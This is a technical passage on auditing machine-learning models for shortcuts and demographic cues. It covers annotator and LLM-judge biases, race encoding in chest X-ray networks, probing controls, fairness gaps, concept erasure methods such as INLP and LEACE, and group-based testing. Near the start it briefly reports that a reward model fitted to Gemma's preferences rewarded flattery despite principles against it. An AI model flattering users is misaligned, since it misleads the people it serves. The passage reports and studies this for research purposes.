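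Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did well on those of the others, so holding out one model as the "new annotator" would not reveal the problem. These models are old, but newer studies have found similar problems when language models choose between answers. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between answers under written principles that explicitly discourage flattery, yet a reward model fitted to its choices still gave flattery a positive weight. The researchers could see this weight and prevent it from being positive because the reward model was a weighted sum of named criteria. In an ordinary reward model, the preference for flattery would be harder to find because it would be one direction among thousands.

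A language model used as a judge can pick up habits from its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a model a few worked examples before asking it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the model's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. A similar excess of rejections had no such effect, though each dataset had only one set of mostly acceptances and one of mostly rejections.

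Judges also differ from one another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four judges favored longer answers and the fourth, Skywork, did not. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. Agreement among judges is not strong evidence that they reflect human preferences either, since *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) found that consistent preferences among language models did not necessarily match what real users engaged with online.

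### When annotators disagree

Differences between annotators are not always a nuisance. Suppose that 60% of people always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices with a score difference of about 0.4 in favor of the short answer. It would fit the same difference if everyone were undecided and chose the short answer 60% of the time. In the first case, a chatbot could satisfy everyone by finding out what each user wants, but the two groups can't be identified from the score, and training the chatbot to maximize that score gives everyone short answers.

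If an author code improves accuracy on a science question, this therefore suggests that the model is exploiting a habit. On a matter of taste, the code may instead supply information that the task requires, and *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) proposes giving models a representation of each annotator for this purpose. Poor results on new annotators could likewise reflect either a learned habit or a real difference in what the new people want. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs several people's labels for the same items, stored separately rather than as a majority vote, to check whether the same people disagree in the same way each time.

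## Testing whether a demographic cue is encoded and whether it is used

An auditor can find many annotators' habits by counting words, but even experts cannot see some nuisance factors in medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists have generally assumed nobody can do. The researchers used self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. They trained the networks on three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a third from Emory University.

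On new patients from the same collection, the networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients from the rest with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. On the other two collections the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.98, so the networks were not just detecting how one hospital takes its images. Similar networks reached AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from outside collections, and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, disease labels with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body size together with 0.65. The networks predicted race about as well in patients with no disease finding as in all patients, and their AUC stayed at 0.92 or higher among patients of similar body mass index. Image quality didn't explain the result either. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital location still predicted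 race well, and so did networks trained on images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. One ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race.

These tests are evidence against any one candidate being the sole explanation, but a combination could still be responsible, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. Body mass index is also a single number, so it misses much of the detail about body shape that an X-ray shows. After training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Disease may therefore matter more than the labels alone suggest, although balancing a dataset usually also shrinks it, which could itself lower the AUC.

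The finding may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not generalize well to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known confounders.

### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

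Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to recognise race, which disease-detection networks are not trained to do. But they also probed a disease-detection network and could predict race from its representation. From this result and the racial disparities that others had reported, they inferred that disease models appear to use race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested that inference by repeating the probe on four frozen networks. One had learned to detect disease from all the patients in CheXpert and another from White patients only. The third had learned to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and the fourth had random weights and no training at all. The AUCs for race were:

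| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disease, all patients** | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| **Disease, White patients only** | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| **ImageNet photographs** | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| **Random weights** | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to connect race with disease. The probe itself learned to recognise race from the network's general-purpose visual features. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses race.

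A more flexible probe makes the problem worse, because it can learn more by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for language models. A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random answer, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on it only by memorising the assignments. Then

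selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes each label words as nouns or verbs with 95% accuracy. In the control task, a coin toss decides each word's label. A probe that has memorised the labels of a fraction m of the test words and guesses the rest will score m + (1 − m)/2 on average. If the first probe scores 60% on the control task and the second scores 93%, their selectivities are 35 and 2 points, and they have memorised about 20% and 86% of the words.

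Now suppose words have their usual tag 90% of the time, and each probe memorises the same share of words on the real task. Memorisation alone would give the first probe 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, so the other 37 points must come from something else in the representation. It would give the second probe 84%, so that probe's 95% is much weaker evidence that the representation encodes grammar.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, an early language model, when they probed it for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

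Selectivity also depends on the representation. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than on the first but more selective (31.4), perhaps because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The answers are random, but they are easier to learn from a representation that identifies each word clearly.

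A control task also has to match what the probe could exploit. Giving each patient a random label would not work for Glocker and colleagues' X-rays. No patient appears in both the training and the test set, so every probe would score at chance on the control and look perfectly selective. The comparison with an ImageNet network is more informative there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a well-matched control for language models. Its probes could have done well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an internal state came from, so one of its controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

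The choice of detector can also change the answer. *SHORTKIT-ML* applied 13 shortcut-detection methods to X-ray representations, and three of them flagged everything. Among CheXpert patients with similar diagnoses, an average of only 3.3 of the other ten methods flagged race.

### Three tests of a disease model

Glocker and colleagues proposed three further tests and ran them on networks trained to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. They focused on two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). For each label they set one decision threshold for all patients, which gave an overall false-positive rate of 20%. A false positive for "no finding" is an ill patient whom the network classifies as healthy.

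The first test was to resample the test set. They drew scans with replacement until the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates, then measured the errors again. The second test was to train one network to predict disease, sex and race together from a shared representation. The rates below are in percent, for White and then Black patients:

| Measure | Original test set | Resampled test set | Network trained on all three tasks |
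|---|---|---|---|
| **"No finding", false positives, CheXpert** | 20, 23 | 20, 20 | 20, 22 |
| **"No finding", false positives, MIMIC-CXR** | 19, 25 | 20, 21 | 18, 27 |
| **Effusion, true positives, CheXpert** | 77, 71 | 78, 72 | 77, 69 |
| **Effusion, true positives, MIMIC-CXR** | 84, 79 | 85, 80 | 86, 74 |

Resampling removed most of the gap for "no finding", so that gap came largely from differences between the groups of patients. Age is one likely reason. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average, and the network's representations of younger patients resembled those of patients with no finding. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other had the same gaps, which also suggests that the gaps came from the test patients, though two American hospitals could share a bias.

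The gap for effusion remained after resampling. Resampling can't show whether the network used race to produce that gap, and it can't correct wrong labels. If doctors had missed more effusions in one group, the balanced test set would contain the same mistakes. Explaining a gap also doesn't remove it. Black patients at Stanford are still younger on average, and at the same threshold the network would still classify 23% of those who are ill as healthy.

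The second test assumes that race labels should affect disease detection if race is informative about disease. The AUCs for both disease labels changed by at most 0.01. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that the labels would also add nothing if the disease network were already using race. They answer that a probe should then predict race from the disease network about as well as the combined network does, but the probe's AUC was about 0.17 lower. This doesn't rule out that the disease network uses race, because a weakly encoded factor can still have a large effect.

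The error rates also suggest that race had some effect on the combined network. On MIMIC-CXR, its detection rate for effusion fell from 79% to 74% among Black patients and rose among White patients. Effusion was less common among Black patients in that dataset (16% of scans, against 27%), so the network may have learned to treat being Black as evidence against effusion. The change could also be chance variation between training runs.

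For the third test, Glocker and colleagues plotted the first four principal components of each network's representation and coloured the points by group. In the disease network, the first component separated "no finding" from effusion, and no obvious pattern appeared for race or sex. In the combined network, sex dominated the first component, disease was clearest in the second, and race was clearest in the third and fourth. They took this to suggest that the three tasks are largely unrelated. But principal components are always at right angles to each other, and the final layer can put weight on several of them.

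Statistical tests showed differences that were not visible in the plots. In the disease network, the second component differed between Black and White patients and, less strongly, between the two disease labels. The effusion scores also differed between Black and White patients, even on the balanced test set. Examining only four of the 1,024 components can't rule out the use of race, because a network's output can depend on a low-variance direction. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but could not explain why effusion detection remained worse for Black patients in CheXpert.

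The same inspection gave a different result for a foundation model, a network pretrained for reuse on many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports clear differences between male and female patients in all four components of the model's representation.

### Encoding and fairness gaps

Another approach is to train many models and check whether those that encode demographics more strongly also treat groups less equally. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes this correlation as a test for shortcuts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied the idea to 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR with different tasks, methods and settings. They measured encoding with a linear probe and defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups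 in the rate of the more dangerous error, which is missing a disease or calling an ill patient healthy.

Stronger encoding correlated with larger gaps, at 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but note that encoding does not by itself imply unfairness. The correlation is better evidence than a single probe, but it doesn't isolate the cause, since a training setting could separately strengthen the encoding and widen the gap. The groups also differed in disease rates, and differences of this kind explained much of the "no finding" gap in Glocker and colleagues' data.

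Some researchers also use encoding itself as a measure of shortcut learning. *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* treats the predictability of sex and race as an established proxy for shortcut learning, and separately compares AUCs across demographic groups.

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the gaps with methods including group distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the representation, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart 20 points more often in one age group than in another, and both methods could close this gap at a similar AUC. For "no finding", however, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well the predicted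 probabilities match the actual disease rates.

These corrections did not reliably hold at new hospitals. Across models, the correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap on outside datasets ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. It was negative for 5 of the 16 pairings of diagnostic label and demographic attribute. One model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between the sexes there, but on MIMIC-CXR its rate of calling ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

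Averaged over 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave a smaller gap on new collections than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the training collection. Adversarial training had the smallest average gap of the methods. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the certainty. Forty-two cases could not produce values that small, so the tests evidently compared bootstrap resamples of those cases.

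### Separating encoding, use and unequal accuracy

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured use more directly, by removing an attribute from the representation. For 24 attributes and six frozen models, they subtracted the part of each MIMIC-CXR representation that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, refitted the disease classifier and recorded how far its AUC fell:

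| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average loss in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex** | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| **Race (Black or White)** | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| **Heart failure** | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The strength of an attribute's association with the disease in the data explained about half of the variation in the losses. How well a probe could read the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point.

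The difference between encoding a demographic cue and using it is especially clear in CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe with three radiologists on 480 X-rays and concluded that the model encodes demographics beyond human levels. Yet Kim and colleagues found that removing race from CheXzero's representation lowered the disease AUC by only 0.0013.

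They also report that removing race hardly changed the difference in AUC between the best and worst racial groups (0.071 before, 0.070 after). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regression predicts the same vector for everyone in a racial group, so subtracting it shifts all of that group's scores by the same amount. A group's AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients within the group, and the shift doesn't change that ranking, so the AUC could change only if the classifier were refitted. The shift could, however, change how many patients in each group fall above a shared threshold, which is where Glocker and colleagues saw the gaps.

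The removal was also only linear, and a nonlinear probe could still read sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 afterwards. A fine-tuned model might therefore use information that the frozen models' linear classifiers did not. A limited check on CheXpert data gave similar results for demographics, but it couldn't include the comparison with heart failure and other illnesses because those records were missing.

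### Whether a model should be free of demographic information

If race has no legitimate role in a diagnosis, removing it from the model's representation seems an obvious precaution. The best empirical argument for this is Yang and colleagues' finding that, at new hospitals, the models that encoded race least were the fairest on average. They point out that race may be linked to disease indirectly, for example through income, and that such links can vary by place and time. A model that relies on them may make errors elsewhere. Doctors would struggle to notice these errors because they can't see race in an X-ray.

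The strictest requirement, that a representation contain no information about race, forces a model to make errors when a condition's prevalence differs between racial groups. Any score computed from such a representation has the same distribution in every group, so any threshold flags the same share of each. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans have the effusion label. A model that flags 22% of both groups must miss at least 5 of every 27 effusions in White patients and flag at least 6 scans without an effusion in every 100 scans of Black patients.

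A weaker requirement is that race be unreadable among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows the shares to differ between groups, but it assumes the diagnoses are right. If doctors had overlooked effusions in Black patients, part of the difference between 27% and 16% would come from their error, and a model that reproduced that error would look accurate. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a recorded difference between groups is real, and the images and labels alone may not be enough to determine that.

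Some differences between demographic groups are clearly real. In the case of breast cancer, for example, Yang and colleagues would match the model's reliance on sex to the true causal effect of sex instead of removing that reliance. Glocker and colleagues cite work showing that fair predictions can sometimes require information about group membership. Forcing equal error rates across groups can also make a model worse for everyone.

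Gichoya and colleagues doubt that "colorblind" models are possible in medical imaging, because their models could still detect race after the images were blurred, cropped and filtered. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that even if demographic information could be removed, this would not guarantee fair behaviour. Gichoya and colleagues prefer to test models for racial bias and design them to equalise outcomes. They recommend that image collections record patients' self-reported race where possible, because without it nobody can calculate error rates for each group.

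## Removing a factor from a representation to test its effect

Kim and colleagues used a form of concept erasure to remove race from X-ray representations. Concept erasure changes a representation so that probes of a stated kind can no longer predict a chosen property from it. If a model uses the property, erasing it should change the model's output. But removing almost anything can change the output somewhat, so the auditor also removes the same number of random directions as the erasure did and checks that this changes the output less.

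Comparing the effect of erasing a factor with the effect of removing one random direction is a fairly weak control. In a representation of 768 numbers, a random direction holds 1/768 of the variance on average, or 0.13%, while the direction of a dominant factor can hold far more. Erasing that factor then changes the representation much more, and could do more damage for that reason alone. A stricter control would remove random directions that together hold about as much variance as the factor.

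After removing the factor, the auditor also has to decide whether to refit the classifier. Leaving the classifier unchanged tests whether the existing model relies on the factor, while refitting it, as Kim and colleagues did, tests whether a new classifier could do without the factor.

### The gender direction in word embeddings

Gender in word embeddings was an early target of erasure. These embeddings give each word a fixed vector of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News articles. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and ran PCA on the differences. They skipped the usual PCA step of subtracting the average difference, because that average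 is what the pairs have in common. One component explained most of the variance, and they used it as the gender direction g.

For words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the component along g and rescaled the result to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

They left words like "queen" alone, and adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

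Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 neutral words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women in the original embedding, and clustered them into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender association with 99.9% accuracy before the removal and 92.5% after it. For a different method, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender in one coordinate and then drops that coordinate, the figures were 100% and 85.6%.

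The reason is that removing g hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. Before rescaling, the similarity of two words is

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

where w⊥ and v⊥ are what remains after the removal. For 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average overlap with g of 0.08 in absolute value. Two such words lose only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of similarity, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

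Many other directions correlate weakly with gender, and their effects add up. Suppose that the male and female words differ by 0.3 standard deviations along each of 100 independent directions. Any one direction would sort the words with 56% accuracy, but the sum of all 100 would sort them with 93% accuracy. Some of these directions may represent topic. The male-associated words included "rookie" and "teammates" and the female-associated ones "sew" and "diets", which a clustering method could separate by topic alone. Erasing everything that predicts gender would therefore also erase some of what the words mean.

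### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked word pairs with directions learned from labeled data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows for a yes-or-no property:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, and scale its weights w to length 1.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every representation: x ← x − (wᵀx)w.
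3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

On another word embedding, 35 rounds of removal reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender association from 100% to 49.3%. The words no longer clustered by gender, but a small neural network could still predict the association with 85.0% accuracy because the method removes only information that linear classifiers can use.

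Many rounds of INLP can also remove a lot of unrelated information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages removed the factor about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the embedding less.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages are enough. It proves that, for any convex loss function, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction exactly when every group has the same average representation. By Jensen's inequality, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average representation. If all the groups share the same average, the classifier can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same prediction.

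Equal averages also mean that the factor z has zero covariance with every number in the representation. Let c = Cov(x, z). Any linear map that sends c to zero satisfies the condition, and the method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that changes the representations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, W whitens the data, P is the orthogonal projection onto the direction of Wc, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. In whitened coordinates, the component along Wc is proportional to the best linear prediction of z, and the other components are uncorrelated with it. LEACE can therefore subtract that one component and leave the others alone. For a single yes-or-no factor and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes

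r(x) = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Suppose that a representation has two numbers. The background z is +1 or −1, the bird s is +2 or −2, and all four combinations are equally common. The first number is z + s and the second is s. Then

Σ = [5 4; 4 4], Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 1.25], c = (1, 0)

where the semicolons separate rows. So cᵀΣ⁻¹x = x₁ − x₂ and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 1, which gives r(x) = (x₂, x₂). The same four inputs show how the methods differ:

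| z, s | Original | Projection along the difference in averages | One round of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+1, +2** | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| **+1, −2** | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−2, −2) |
| **−1, +2** | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| **−1, −2** | (−3, −2) | (0, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (−2, −2) |

The groups' averages differ by (2, 0), so the projection deletes the first number, including its information about the bird, for an average squared change of 5. LEACE uses the second number to calculate how much of the first comes from the bird and removes only z, for an average squared change of 1. The best probe for the background is x₁ − x₂, so INLP removes the direction (1, −1). The remaining component still has a higher average when z is +1, and removing it too would leave nothing.

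The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser, and it doesn't cover nonlinear probes or a model's later layers, which are nonlinear. It doesn't even cover the accuracy of linear probes. For example, if one group has the values −1, −1 and 2 and another has 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but guessing the group from the sign is right two times out of three.

### Amnesic probing

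Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They removed each property from the final representation and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment BERT could see that word in its input, so it started at about 94%. The results, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

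| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammatical role** | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| **Detailed part of speech** | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| **Basic part of speech** | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| **Type of named entity** | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| **Start of a phrase** | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
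| **End of a phrase** | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property may not matter to the output even if a probe can detect it.

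Besides random removal, Elazar and colleagues used a selectivity control. They attached the correct value of the removed property to each representation and trained the output layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical role, which reached only 73.8%. INLP had removed 738 of 768 dimensions for that property, so it had evidently removed much other information too.

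Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for the first three properties. LEACE needed to remove at most 45 directions, while INLP removed up to 779. Word accuracy, again from a starting point of 94.1%, was:

| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
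| **Grammatical role** | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| **Detailed part of speech** | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| **Basic part of speech** | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, but the effects were far smaller than the original experiment suggested. Probe accuracy still didn't predict the size of the effects, since basic part of speech was the easiest property for a probe to detect, yet removing it had the smallest effect.

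Removing a property from one layer may also understate its importance, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed basic part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer, fitting each eraser on the output of the layers already scrubbed. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. A similar method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so switching erasers increased the loss more than scrubbing with LEACE did.

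### When the factor and the core feature are correlated

If the factor correlates with the core feature, erasing the factor also removes part of the core feature, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing either one. None of these controls solves this problem, which is the most important one for confounds.

Suppose that a representation has a bird number b, which is ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a background number g, which is exactly ±1. The two match in 95% of pictures, a correlation of 0.9. A classifier that predicts the bird from the sign of b and ignores g is right 97.7% of the time. The covariance with the background is c = (0.9, 1), and LEACE gives

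r(b, g) = (b − 0.9g, 0)

A waterbird's bird number now averages only 0.1 over water and 1.9 over land. The noise is much larger than 0.1, so the classifier's accuracy falls to 60%, even though it never used the background.

Both controls would miss this mistake. In a long representation, removing one random direction would hardly affect accuracy. Adding the background back would let a retrained classifier compute b from b − 0.9g and g, so accuracy would recover fully. INLP could do even worse. Even if its first round removed only g, the sign of b would still match the background in 93% of pictures, so the next round would remove the bird as well.

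The probes used for removal can also pick up correlated features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) uses a setup designed to favour learning only the intended concept, but the probe still puts some weight on other features.

An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows how hard real results are to interpret. They trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets, varied how strongly sentiment correlated with the writer's race, and then used INLP to remove race. When race and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from Black writers and 80% of the negative ones did not, it fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop probably occurred because the network could no longer use race as a shortcut. But 67% is also below the 75% in the balanced case, so either INLP also removed information about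 sentiment, or the network had learned less about sentiment because race predicted it so well.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no linear eraser can avoid the conflict. They studied chest X-rays in which 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for other images, regardless of tubes. Then it must average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Erasing the tube makes those two averages equal. A score that still detects collapsed lungs must therefore have different averages with and without a tube among images with the same diagnosis. In the bird example, this difference is the gap between 0.1 and 1.9 among waterbirds, which a probe could use to rank the backgrounds with an AUC of 0.99.

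After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier predicted people's professions with 77.3% accuracy, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This may be because LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women over all the biographies together, which can leave gender readable within a profession.

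He and colleagues propose erasing the factor only within each diagnosis, which they call TC-LEACE. It replaces c with the covariance among images with the same diagnosis, and so removes up to two directions. With representations from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, the AUCs were:

| Representation | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Collapsed lung, neural network | Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis |
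|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| **LEACE** | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| **TC-LEACE** | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

The linear classifier's loss was 0.176 under LEACE but 0.042 under TC-LEACE, which left the tubes no easier to detect. The smaller loss is the better estimate of how much the classifier relied on the tubes, and an auditor who saw only the larger one might conclude that it relied on them heavily. The estimate depends on few examples, since only about 170 of the 19,237 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. The original classifier probably used the tubes to some extent, because its score ranked images by tube status slightly better than the diagnosis itself would. On pairs of attributes in CelebA, TC-LEACE had an advantage only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

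In the bird example, erasing the background within each kind of bird leaves b unchanged, and the classifier keeps its 97.7% accuracy. Fitting ordinary LEACE on pictures with balanced backgrounds has the same effect, because c is then (0, 1). Both remedies need labels for the bird and the background and some pictures of every combination of bird and background.

Other repairs are less effective. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires the erased representation to keep its covariance with the task label. When He and colleagues tested this, retrained linear classifiers performed almost exactly as they did after LEACE, because both methods delete the same direction. They also tested a regression-based subtraction much like the one Kim and colleagues used. Among images with the same diagnosis, a neural network could detect the tubes more easily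 after the subtraction than in the original representation. This does not cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' small losses for race, but their larger losses for heart failure could partly reflect disease information that the subtraction removed.

### Nonlinear erasure

After He and colleagues used LEACE to remove attributes from CelebA representations, linear probes recovered the attributes with an average AUC of at most 0.554, but small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. A removal test can therefore show no effect even when the model uses the factor nonlinearly.

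*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removing a factor so that nonlinear probes cannot recover it as largely an open problem. Several methods now attempt it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the factor gradually and measure how much task performance drops at each step. They report smaller drops for representations from more capable models, which separate the factors better. *MANCE* (2026) constrains any eraser to keep the edited representation close to those the model would naturally produce, which reduces damage to other information.

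Guarantees that a factor has been erased need strong assumptions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a method that erases a concept perfectly, but the representations must take only finitely many values and their distribution must be known. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives its guarantees by requiring that the erased representation be independent of the factor and that the two together be enough to reconstruct the original. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the factor in encrypted form.

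Even perfect erasure would not establish what a fall in accuracy means. He et al. prove that if the factor and the label are associated, a representation that is independent of the factor but informative about the label must contain information about the factor among inputs with the same label. This can also happen without an association. For example, if the label and the factor are independent coin tosses and the representation is their XOR, the representation alone contains no information about the factor, but combined with the label it determines the factor exactly.

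## Testing behaviour by group, by new site and by edited input

Erasing a factor requires access to the model's representation, which outside auditors often don't have. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still measure the model's accuracy for each group, test it on data from a new site, or edit the suspected factor in an input and see whether the output changes.

### Choosing groups and counting examples

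A group test should split the data by both the suspected factor and the correct label, because a shortcut raises accuracy where the two agree and lowers it where they conflict. Splitting by the factor alone can hide the drop. In the invented test of 1,000 bird pictures, the classifier was right on 98% of all pictures with water and 96% of all pictures with land, but on only 40% of the waterbirds on land.

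Every added factor multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each. To see what this does to the precision, one can use Wilson's 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n examples, where z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 40% came from 10 right answers out of 25, which gives an interval of 23% to 59%. With 250 pictures and the same accuracy, the interval would be 34% to 46%. Even a perfect score on a small group proves little, since 13 right answers out of 13 are compatible with a true accuracy of 77%.

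Picking the lowest of several imprecise accuracy estimates also makes a model look worse than it is. If a model is 80% accurate on each of four groups and the test set has 25 examples per group, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 72%, and with sixteen such groups it averages about 66%. An auditor can avoid this bias by using half of the data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy.

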